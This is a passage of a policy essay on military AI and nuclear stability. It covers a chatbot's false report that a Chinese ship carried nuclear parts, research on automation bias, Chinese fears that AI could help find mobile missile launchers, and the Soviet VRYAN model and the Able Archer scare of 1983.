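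CNN also could not tell whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so their error rates may be similar. But the type of tool affects how easily the analyst could have caught the mistake. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes a system that drew on intercepts stored in government databases, so the analyst may never have read them. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed the intercepts to the chatbot and so at least had access to them.

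The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. Israel National News attributes it to the same person who called the report "entirely false", while The Indian Express attributes the two remarks to different people. War would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, and both governments to refuse to back down. In The Maritime Executive's view, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but because the error was caught in time, the episode was only a misuse of resources. The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The dispute soured relations but led to no fighting.

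Two days after CNN's story, the state newspaper Global Times published responses from Chinese analysts in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. Shen Yi of Fudan University called for joint mechanisms to stop technical failures from turning into security crises. He said this would not require either country to share its algorithms or military models.

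### Where checking failed

The analyst had the first chance to catch the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is unclear whether the analyst knew the answer was wrong, or what checks anyone made before the report reached the people preparing the operation.

The mix of sources may have made the answer look stronger than it was. Intelligence officers have more confidence in a claim when two independent sources support it. But if an intercept mentions the ship and a trade website lists a pump with both civilian and nuclear uses, neither source shows that the ship is carrying nuclear components. If a chatbot infers this by combining them, the claim has no independent support, however many documents it has processed. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told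 Global Times that analysts need to keep their traditional practice of checking information against several sources. This helps only if they look for support outside the chatbot's answer.

The second use of AI made the error harder for others to notice. An officer who received a chatbot transcript would probably have asked whether anyone had verified it, but the same claim in a standard report looked like a trained analyst's assessment of the evidence. According to Ynetnews, officials told CNN that parts of the military and intelligence services use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations.

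Urgency probably shortened the review as well. A ship at sea may reach port before it can be boarded, and nuclear components are alarming enough that an officer would rather start preparing to board at once and check the report in the meantime. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may trust them too readily. They were speaking about analysts in general, so these problems may not explain this case.

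People caught the error by asking what the report was based on. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, while the other accounts mention only officials. None of them explains why they asked. The military's procedures may require such a review before every boarding, in which case they worked, although very late. But if one officer happened to have doubts, the military was lucky and the next false report might get through.

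It is also hard to say how common such errors are. One source told CNN that similar ones had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence services but gave no number, and any count would leave out errors that nobody caught. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service, in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a serious false report, there would already have been dozens. But most prompts are probably about routine office work, and nobody has said that this analyst used GenAI.mil.

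### Automation bias: an experiment in nine countries

The analyst apparently accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it enough, which is automation bias. The targeting staff at Central Command may have made a different version of the same mistake before the Minab strike, when they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. In the ship case, the software instead made a positive claim, which the analyst passed on.

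*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people defer to such claims in a military task, and also looked for the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject software despite evidence that it is reliable. It surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Russia, Britain, France, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those in China and Russia covered only city dwellers.

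Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and the aircraft's features were partly or wholly obscured. After most answers they received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could then change their answer. In one round out of nine, on average, they got no advice and had to keep their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied at random whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

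Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but that figure understates the adviser's influence. Right and wrong advice were about equally common, so the adviser must have disagreed with the respondent in about half the rounds. If respondents changed their answer only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in nearly half of those rounds.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to trust it but not enough to recognise its limits. The table shows the estimated chance that a respondent would change an answer after advice from an algorithm.

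| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and using AI) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the differences are modest. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions entirely right, so the study barely tests the upper end of the knowledge scale. The result is also hard to square with the officials' worry about younger analysts, who use AI often and so should be past the peak on experience. Frequent use may not teach analysts where a chatbot fails, particularly if nobody tells them when an answer was wrong.

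A larger weakness is that the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a high rate is not necessarily a sign of bias. Respondents got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice. A closer measure of bias counts only changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Among respondents who had done poorly in practice, about half of these changes were improvements for people with little AI background, rising to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped people judge when to follow its advice.

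When Horowitz and Kahn described the advisers as thoroughly tested, respondents changed their answers more often for the human analyst than for the algorithm. People with perfect practice scores did so about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested algorithm and 16 per cent for one still in testing. For a well-tested human, the rate was about 24 per cent regardless of practice score. In the ship case, the standard report presented a chatbot's answer as a human analyst's work, so experienced officers had no reason to apply the extra doubt they might have had about software.

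Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are suitable subjects because the personnel who identify aircraft are fairly junior and need no political expertise. But an intelligence analyst has training, more than ten seconds to decide and a career at stake, all of which should encourage checking. The experiment also used short recommendations rather than the fluent explanations a chatbot writes. Defense One (2026) describes newer research on chatbots. In a January study from the Wharton business school, users spent less and less time scrutinising a chatbot's answers and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. A Princeton paper from February found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gave people false confidence. An analyst who already suspected the ship could easily have asked a leading question, although CNN's sources did not describe the wording.

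### How far the case bears on striking first

American officers planned the boarding to stop a cargo, not to preempt an attack. The United States was not at war with China, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the officers feared a Chinese attack. The analyst was already looking at the ship, and the software supplied only a false reason to act against it. The case is therefore evidence that a false target can lead a military to move its forces, but it offers little evidence about the pressure to strike first.

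A boarding also leaves more chances to catch a mistake than a missile strike does. Aircraft can turn back, and even if the boarding party had reached the ship, it might have found the mistake by opening the cargo. A missile may destroy the evidence that the target was a mistake. China's leaders would still have had to decide how to respond to armed Americans seizing a ship, and they would have had no way of knowing that a chatbot was responsible.

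The same mistake about a report's origin could matter much more in a crisis over Taiwan. Suppose an American commander puts the risk of a Chinese attack at 5 per cent, and then receives a report that missile units are preparing to fire. Suppose such a report would appear in 90 per cent of cases in which an attack was coming. If it is an unchecked chatbot answer, it might also appear in 10 per cent of cases in which no attack was coming. 1,000 such situations would then produce 45 true reports and 95 false ones, so the commander should put the risk at 32 per cent. But a commander who mistakes the report for ordinary intelligence, with a false-alarm rate of only 1 per cent, will put the risk at 83 per cent.

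With the strike threshold of 0.40 from the earlier example, the first estimate is a reason to wait and the second is a reason to strike. A label showing that the claim came from a chatbot could therefore prevent a war in this example. If better targeting on both sides has lowered the threshold to 0.15, even 32 per cent is above it, so the label is not enough and somebody has to find out whether the report is true.

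### A check that has to take minutes

A proper check might take two hours, because an officer has to find the analyst, retrieve the manifest and the intercepts, and perhaps ask a specialist what a piece of equipment is for. Before a boarding, officers can do this while the ship is still at sea, and postpone the operation if they need longer. But if the target is a mobile launcher that will be in the open for only 15 minutes, the commander has to either fire on an unchecked report or let the launcher go.

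In a few minutes, an officer could read a note on the report's origin or telephone the analyst. The officer could also ask another AI system to review the evidence, but that system might make the same mistake if it relied on the same data. Respondents in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment deferred to advice more often in the harder rounds, so a hurried reviewer with poor images may rely more heavily on software, even though such cases have the greatest need for an independent check.

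More targets would leave even less time for each. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven targeting system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. With the same number of reviewers, each target would get a fifth of the attention. Manson warned that commanders still make the final decision but are losing the ability to cross-check what they approve.

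Analysts can do some checking before a crisis, such as confirming over several weeks that a building is a command post and recording how they know. A report that a particular launcher is preparing to fire is the kind most likely to persuade a commander to strike first, but analysts cannot check it in advance.

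## The search for China's nuclear missiles

China relies on mobile launchers carrying nuclear missiles for part of its second-strike capability. If AI let the United States find nearly all of these launchers, Chinese leaders might prepare to fire sooner rather than risk losing their missiles. Analysts disagree about whether such a search could succeed, but Chinese military researchers are already worried about it.

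### What Chinese researchers fear

On 23 November 2026 the *New York Times* published a review by its chief China correspondent, Chris Buckley, of more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies. The researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing fears an attack on any weapon as soon as it leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the review. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University described a combined threat in which AI reconnaissance and precision weapons would destroy most of the missiles, and American missile defences would intercept the few that China fired back.

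The review includes a claim by two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing that the United States could use AI and other technologies to cut its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* describes this as a scenario, and the two researchers did not measure any American system. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the *Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape everything that informs those decisions.

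La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that Buckley documented fears and forecasts. He did not find proof that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and he cited no official statement from Beijing. Researchers who work for an army also have a professional interest in describing threats to it.

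The fear is older than current AI systems. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Saalman (2026) describes a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University. They argued that AI could cause trouble just by weakening the credibility of retaliation, even if it didn't make a whole arsenal vulnerable. They expected leaders to face more pressure to strike first, and to have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war. A threatened country could attack the enemy's sensors or feed them false data, but Chen and Zhu thought these measures could themselves lead to misjudgement and accidental escalation.

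Chen and Zhu also saw ways AI could help. Better reconnaissance gives more credible information to governments that distrust each other, and a country can strengthen its silos so that more missiles survive. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce the risk of misjudgement.

Saalman adds that much of this Chinese work draws on Western writing, especially American. The studies are therefore not all independent assessments of what American AI can do. Some probably repeat American claims, which American analysts may then take as Chinese confirmation. Although the studies are good evidence of what Chinese researchers believe, they don't reliably show how vulnerable the missiles are.

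### China's nuclear forces

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the Federation of American Scientists' annual estimate, puts the Chinese stockpile at about 620 warheads. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) puts it in the low 600s at the end of 2024 and forecasts more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States and Russia each have about 1,800 warheads deployed and thousands in total.

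The table uses estimates by Kristensen and colleagues, except for the number of road-mobile long-range launchers, which is their total of 475 land-based long-range launchers minus the silos.

| Part of the force | Size | What an attacker can see |
|---|---|---|
| New silos for solid-fuel missiles | 320, in three desert fields | Every silo, but not which ones hold missiles |
| Silos for older liquid-fuel missiles | 18, growing to 48 | Fixed sites in the mountains |
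| Road-mobile long-range launchers | Roughly 107 to 137 | Garrisons, and vehicles in the open |
| DF-26 regional launchers | About 300, with perhaps 100 nuclear warheads | Vehicles in the open, but not which warhead they carry |
| Missile submarines | 6, with 12 missiles each | Submarines in port |
| Nuclear bombers | About 20 | One known base, and possibly a second |

AI adds little to the search for silos, because anyone can find them in commercial satellite images. It is harder to tell which silos hold missiles. The US Department of Defense says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos. SIPRI estimated that China had loaded "hundreds" of missiles by January 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. But Kristensen and colleagues examined images from several commercial satellite companies and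 saw no widespread loading. This uncertainty protects China, because an attacker who cannot tell an empty silo from a full one has to aim at all 320. At two warheads each, that would use more than a third of the deployed American arsenal. Software that could spot loading operations would remove some of that protection.

The submarines add less security than one would expect from a fleet of six. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed four at their base on Hainan Island and the other two at a shipyard, so none were at sea. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first submarines of this type were about 100 times louder than the quietest Russian or American ones. In a war, China would probably keep its submarines close to its coast, protected by ships and aircraft.

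China also stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. A surprise attack on the storage sites could therefore prevent much of the retaliation even if the attacker found no launchers. Kristensen and colleagues think an attack is more likely to follow rising tension, which would give China time to fit the warheads. But fitting them means moving warheads by road and rail and driving launchers out of their garrisons. Brown says Beijing worries about these movements, so the force may be easiest to attack while it is getting ready.

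### Finding a moving launcher

A picture of a launcher shows where it was when the satellite passed overhead. If it can move at a speed v in any direction, then after a time t it may be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π × (v × t)²

At 60 kilometres an hour, the area grows as follows.

| Time since the last sighting | Farthest distance | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 km | About 80 km² |
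| 30 minutes | 30 km | About 2,800 km² |
| 60 minutes | 60 km | About 11,300 km² |

Because the time is squared, waiting six times as long makes the area 36 times as large. Suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. Covering the area would take about three warheads after five minutes and at least 100 after 30 minutes. To attack 100 launchers, a country would need about 300 warheads after five minutes and at least 10,000 after 30, so the age of the information matters more than the sharpness of the picture.

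The same formula shows roughly what the 90-second scenario would change. Suppose American leaders take 30 minutes to decide and a missile from the United States takes another 30 to arrive. The launcher has an hour to move and could be anywhere within about 11,300 square kilometres. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the launcher has 31.5 minutes and the area shrinks to about 3,100 square kilometres, which is still far too much to cover. Faster decisions cannot shorten the missile's flight. To get close to the five-minute figure, an attacker would have to keep the launcher in view during the flight and redirect the weapon, or fire from much closer to China.

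Mobile launchers are heavy vehicles that need solid ground and strong bridges, so an attacker who knows the roads and the usual parking places can ignore much of the area within driving distance. China has responded with a newer launcher, the DF-31AG, that travels better off the road. Launchers can also drive into tunnels, where satellites cannot see them. Kristensen and colleagues think even a large nuclear power could not stop all retaliation from launchers in tunnels spread across vast mountain areas.

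AI could help most by sorting through images. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and in darkness, but they produce far more than people can examine. Software can examine them all, although it has difficulty finding rare targets. Suppose it examines images of 100 launchers and 100,000 lorries of similar size, recognises 99 per cent of the launchers, and mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers. It will report 99 launchers and 1,000 lorries, so only about one report in eleven will be correct. Intercepted radio signals or a second look could remove many of the false reports, but both take time, and China can add decoys. The US Department of Defense thinks China is probably developing jammers specifically against radar satellites.

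### Destroying every launcher

Finding one launcher is much easier than leaving China with none. If an attacker has the same chance, q, of destroying each of n launchers, and the attempts are independent, an average of n × (1 − q) launchers survive and the chance that none survives is qⁿ. For 100 launchers, close to the number of long-range missiles that China can move by road, the results are as follows.

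| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher can expect ten missiles to survive, some of which may carry several warheads. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a 99.9 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, and still has to deal with the silos and submarines.

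A search run by one piece of software would probably violate the assumption of independence, because a new kind of camouflage that hides one launcher from the software may hide every launcher that uses it. Suppose that the search works perfectly 98 per cent of the time, but misses half the launchers in the remaining 2 per cent. The average number of survivors is still one, but the chance that none survives is now 98 per cent instead of 37, and if the attack fails, 50 launchers survive. Linked outcomes can therefore make a disarming strike look more attractive while making failure far worse. The attacker could not find out beforehand which case applied, because no exercise can reproduce what China would do during a real attack. Other shared causes, such as a stolen deployment plan or a failure of the Chinese command network, would help the attacker.

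Missile defence helps the attacker only once the search is nearly complete. If defences stop half of the surviving missiles, the chance that none gets through rises from 37 to 61 per cent at a 99 per cent success rate. At a 90 per cent success rate, the chance stays below 1 per cent. Kristensen and colleagues note that American missile defences are not designed to stop a Chinese attack, but Sun's concern makes sense if Chinese planners expect AI to help find nearly all of their missiles.

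China can also build more launchers. With 300 instead of 100, a 99 per cent success rate leaves three survivors on average, and the chance that none survives falls from 37 to 5 per cent. An attacker would have to raise its success rate to about 99.7 per cent to restore the 37 per cent chance. When the success rate is already this high, adding launchers is probably easier than improving the search.

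### The dispute over secure retaliation

For decades governments assumed that no first strike could destroy a large nuclear arsenal. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is undermining this assumption. States have protected their weapons by hardening them, such as in concrete silos, or by concealing them. In an abstract for a talk on the same research, Lieber explains that more accurate weapons have made hardening less effective, and better remote sensing has made weapons harder to conceal. Lieber and Press conclude that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should improve its ability to attack enemy nuclear forces and avoid cutting its own arsenal.

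Lieber and Press wrote before the recent advances in AI, which should strengthen the part of their argument about concealment. Accuracy matters mainly for striking silos, whose positions are known, while sensing matters mainly for finding mobile launchers and submarines. In *Correspondence* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Snyder and Pelopidas replied that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were vulnerable. That objection applies less to China, whose submarines are noisier and spend more time in port, so the case for a new era depends heavily on which country's forces one considers.

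The Chinese political scientist Wu Riqiang starts from a lower standard of security. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate what China could have fired back after a Soviet attack in 1984 or an American one in 2000 or 2010. In all three cases, retaliation was "far from assured". China had not rushed to fix this, so Wu concludes that its leaders need very little to feel they can deter an attack. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he calls the principle "first strike uncertainty". To be deterred, the attacker only has to lack confidence that a disarming strike would succeed completely. By that standard, even the 99 per cent row of the table may be enough, since it leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one missile survives.

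Wu also expects China to keep up with American improvements. In a summary of a talk on his model, he considers it highly unlikely that the United States could reduce China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical resources (Wu 2019). His estimates do not show what would happen in an attack today, because they cover a period before the new silo fields and AI-assisted search, which would change the estimates in opposite directions.

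Wu (2022), in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, applied this work to a conventional war and examined three ways it could turn nuclear by mistake: China might fire its missiles for fear of losing them, somebody might launch without authority or by accident, or one side might strike to limit the damage it expected to suffer. He judged the overall risk to be "extremely low", provided both sides showed restraint, based on the survivability of Chinese forces and the way China controls them. Talmadge, who published a study of strikes on the mainland five years earlier, was considerably more worried, partly because she considered what leaders might believe after losing contact with some of their forces, whereas Wu focused mainly on what would survive.

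Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined whether AI could end secure retaliation in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" They doubt that it will, although they accept that a state which escaped retaliation could threaten and coerce its rivals almost at will. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed them for 80,000 Hours, AI would have to remove an enemy's ability to retaliate, for example by making it possible to locate and destroy all of its nuclear weapons. Against China, an attacker would have to succeed against silos, lorries in tunnels and any submarines at sea within the same short period, because mediocre results against any one of these would leave China able to retaliate.

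AI may also help the side that is hiding its missiles. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes an argument by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, that AI could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". The arithmetic on lorries partly supports him, since a decoy only has to raise the number of false reports. But a decoy that works against today's software may not work against next year's, and China might not learn that it had stopped working.

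By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that one side could endanger deterrence if its AI were far better than the other's. Evidence from present systems cannot settle this, because the argument depends on a lead that large. Perry World House also cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. This motive for striking would come from the peacetime AI race.

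Much of the disagreement is about how many missiles must survive a first strike to deter it. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, explains that optimists think even a small chance of retaliation is enough. If losing one city is intolerable, an American president would need a result close to the bottom row of the table, and no public evidence suggests that AI can achieve it. But if a president already believed that nuclear war was certain, reducing the number of incoming missiles from 100 to ten could look worthwhile. The case for secure retaliation is therefore strong in peacetime but weaker during a war.

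### More missiles and faster launches

Whether or not the United States can find China's nuclear missiles, China can respond to the fear that it can in two main ways. It can build more weapons so that enough survive, or it can plan to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles once sensors detect an incoming attack and before the enemy's weapons land. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) identified both options in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, before China's present nuclear expansion began.

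China has built more weapons, but AI cannot have been the original reason. Fear of AI is better understood as a new reason to continue the buildup. Xi Jinping began expanding the force about a decade ago, and work on the new silo fields started in 2020, well before the American military used AI targeting on a large scale. Kristensen and colleagues list other likely causes, including American missile defences, improvements in Russian and Indian forces, and national prestige. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, also separates technical from political causes.

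The main evidence that China is moving towards launch on warning, which Chinese officers call an "early warning counterstrike", comes from the Pentagon's report of December 2025. The Pentagon says China probably made progress in 2024 and early 2025 by launching two more satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch. These satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. This detection time is unrelated to the 90-second decision scenario. Large ground radars can then confirm the attack. In December 2024 the Rocket Force fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre, a skill needed for a rapid launch from silos. The Pentagon believes the loaded silos are meant for launch on warning.

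An exercise in November 2021 suggests the same. An umpire told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The usual procedure was to leave, but the commander ordered a "launch on the spot". Chinese reports did not specify whether the battalion had a nuclear role.

Kristensen and colleagues do not think this evidence proves a formal change of policy. The same satellites and silos would let China disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis without necessarily firing on warning. The United States and Russia have long operated similar systems. China also has practical reasons to go slowly, since Xi has dismissed many senior Rocket Force officers for corruption, and American intelligence found that some silo lids did not work properly. A leader who distrusts the officers in charge of the missiles is unlikely to give them warheads in peacetime. The Pentagon's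 evidence therefore supports the claim that China is building the ability to launch on warning, but it is weaker evidence that China has decided to rely on that ability.

More launchers allow Chinese leaders to wait, because enough missiles would survive even if the warning were real, whereas launch on warning requires them to decide before the first explosion. If an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the alert takes four and the Chinese launch takes six, leaders have 20 minutes to decide. If a submarine fires from closer and its missile arrives in 15 minutes, they have five. In that time, officers also have to find out whether the satellite detected a real launch or something else.

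Having less time makes false alarms more dangerous, even if they become no more common. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs every five years, and officers with plenty of time fail to recognise one in 1,000. Over 50 years, the chance of a disastrous mistake is about 1 per cent. If haste increases the failure rate to one in 100, the chance rises to nearly 10 per cent. Storing warheads away from the missiles now provides a second safeguard, because a missile without a warhead cannot start a nuclear war by mistake. Launch on warning requires warheads to be on the missiles already, so China would have to give up that safeguard too.

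Better AI could reduce false alarms, as the Dalian academic hoped, by comparing satellite and radar data faster than people can. But two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic. A warning system with no data from real attacks also has to be trained on simulated ones, so its designers cannot be sure how it would handle an unfamiliar event.

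Defence Industry Europe reports that some Americans are calling for more warheads on existing missiles in response to China's new deployments. No treaty prevents this, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. More warheads would make it easier for the United States to target all the places where Chinese missiles might be, which would give China another reason to add launchers or fire sooner. Perkovich (2022), in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, expects both governments to have the resources to keep each other's society vulnerable for the foreseeable future. If so, both will spend a great deal on this competition without becoming safe.

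### Why belief can matter as much as fact

Chinese leaders cannot observe how well American software finds their launchers. Suppose they have 100 launchers and the true chance of destroying each one is 90 per cent, but they believe it is 99. They would expect one launcher to survive, when in fact about ten would. With ten survivors they could wait for proof of an attack, but expecting only one gives them a reason to adopt launch on warning, scatter the force early in a crisis or let lower commanders fire if they lose contact with Beijing. All of these steps are dangerous, and China could take them even if the American AI did not work.

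China's belief about how vulnerable its missiles are has less effect on whether it would strike first without any warning. China could not disarm the United States, whose submarines would survive and retaliate. In Ellsberg's formula, striking first (F) is therefore almost as bad for China as being struck first (S), and the strike threshold is close to 1. Defense Priorities describes the contrary view that smaller nuclear states have incentives to "go early and go massively" before they lose their forces. That reasoning better fits a state that hopes to stop an invasion by using nuclear weapons against troops and bases. A large first strike would not save China, so the more likely dangers are an early launch on a false warning and a limited nuclear attack meant to make the United States stop fighting.

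Talmadge warned that even conventional strikes on the mainland could set this off. China publicly promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but according to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately in the past that it reserves the right to use them if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces.

American beliefs matter too. If a president's advisers mistook a 90 per cent success rate for 99.9 per cent, they would expect no Chinese missiles to survive, and a disarming strike could look safe. The first day of the war with Iran may encourage this kind of mistake.

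Washington has done little to calm the fear. Glaser and Fetter (2016) report that Chinese experts reacted with distrust when American officials would not answer the question "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?" A clear answer would reassure Beijing about American intentions but not about American capabilities, because the United States cannot show that it is unable to find the launchers without revealing what its sensors can see. Inspectors could check this no more easily than the warning standards Schelling discussed. The fear may also make China less willing to accept limits on an arsenal that is still much smaller than the American one, as La Nouvelle Tribune reports.

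## Russia and NATO: fear of surprise attack from 1983 to today

Soviet leaders feared an American surprise attack forty years before Chinese researchers began to worry about American AI, and the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer program to try to measure the danger. The program was primitive by today's standards, but officials in Moscow had to decide how far to trust its output, much as a government using AI to help detect an attack would today.

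### The VRYAN model

The KGB called the program VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack, though historians often write RYaN. The fullest official American account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the US government released in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

According to the Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data, reportedly based on the factors Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date. The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it, and the KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, every month.

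| Soviet score | How the KGB read it |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior; the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

A partly blacked-out passage adds that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. The source of this claim is missing, so it could reflect anything from a plan to one officer's opinion. The Board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans and did not know how much the model influenced the Politburo.

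The score measured the balance of power, not the chance of an attack. KGB analysts connected the two by assuming that the United States might strike if it became decisively stronger. A slowing Soviet economy could therefore look like a growing danger of war, even if Washington had not changed its plans. A Soviet attack based on the score alone would have been preventive rather than preemptive, because it would not have required any sign that an American attack was coming.

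The fear reflected a real weakness. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads are far more than Wu thinks is needed to deter an attacker, but a general who had to carry out the war plan would have seen the shortfall as a failure.

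### The pressure to send alarming reports

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and made watching for signs of a nuclear attack their top priority. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations in NATO countries a standing order to look for such signs and report every two weeks, even if they found nothing.

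Moscow thought that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself, so KGB officers looked for signs of such a decision. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, describes lists of these signs, which included full car parks at the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinners, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums moving their collections.

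The London officers who worked on these reports did not believe a surprise attack was near, according to the Board, but they sent whatever they could find. In March 1984 the London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Moscow also praised the station's report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. KGB reports usually left out their exact sources, so headquarters could not easily tell a newspaper story from a secret. The reports added to the leaders' fear, and the leaders then demanded more.

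This pressure made the reports less informative. Suppose Moscow thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack in the next fortnight, and a station would raise the alarm in 90 per cent of the fortnights before a real attack. If the station raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary fortnights, an alarm should increase Moscow's estimate to 27 per cent. But if pressure from headquarters has raised the false-alarm rate to 60 per cent, an alarm should increase the estimate only to 3 per cent. Headquarters would overreact if it still assumed the lower rate. The American officers who received the false report on the Chinese ship were in a similar position, because they did not know how the analyst had produced it.

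A frightened commander could cause the same problem by setting an AI system to flag anything that might be a launcher preparing to fire.

### Able Archer, November 1983

Each year NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. In its scenario, Soviet troops invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The exercise tested new communication procedures and, for the first time, simulated NATO forces moving from normal readiness through several levels of alert.

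The exercise came after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, and just before the United States was due to station new Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Board found that the Soviet Union and its allies reacted to the exercise on a scale never seen before. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Soviet air units suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

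Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness. If American forces had also gone on alert, KGB officers would have had a real alert to report. The Board judged that the American officers had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance", since nobody had told them what the Soviet behaviour might mean.

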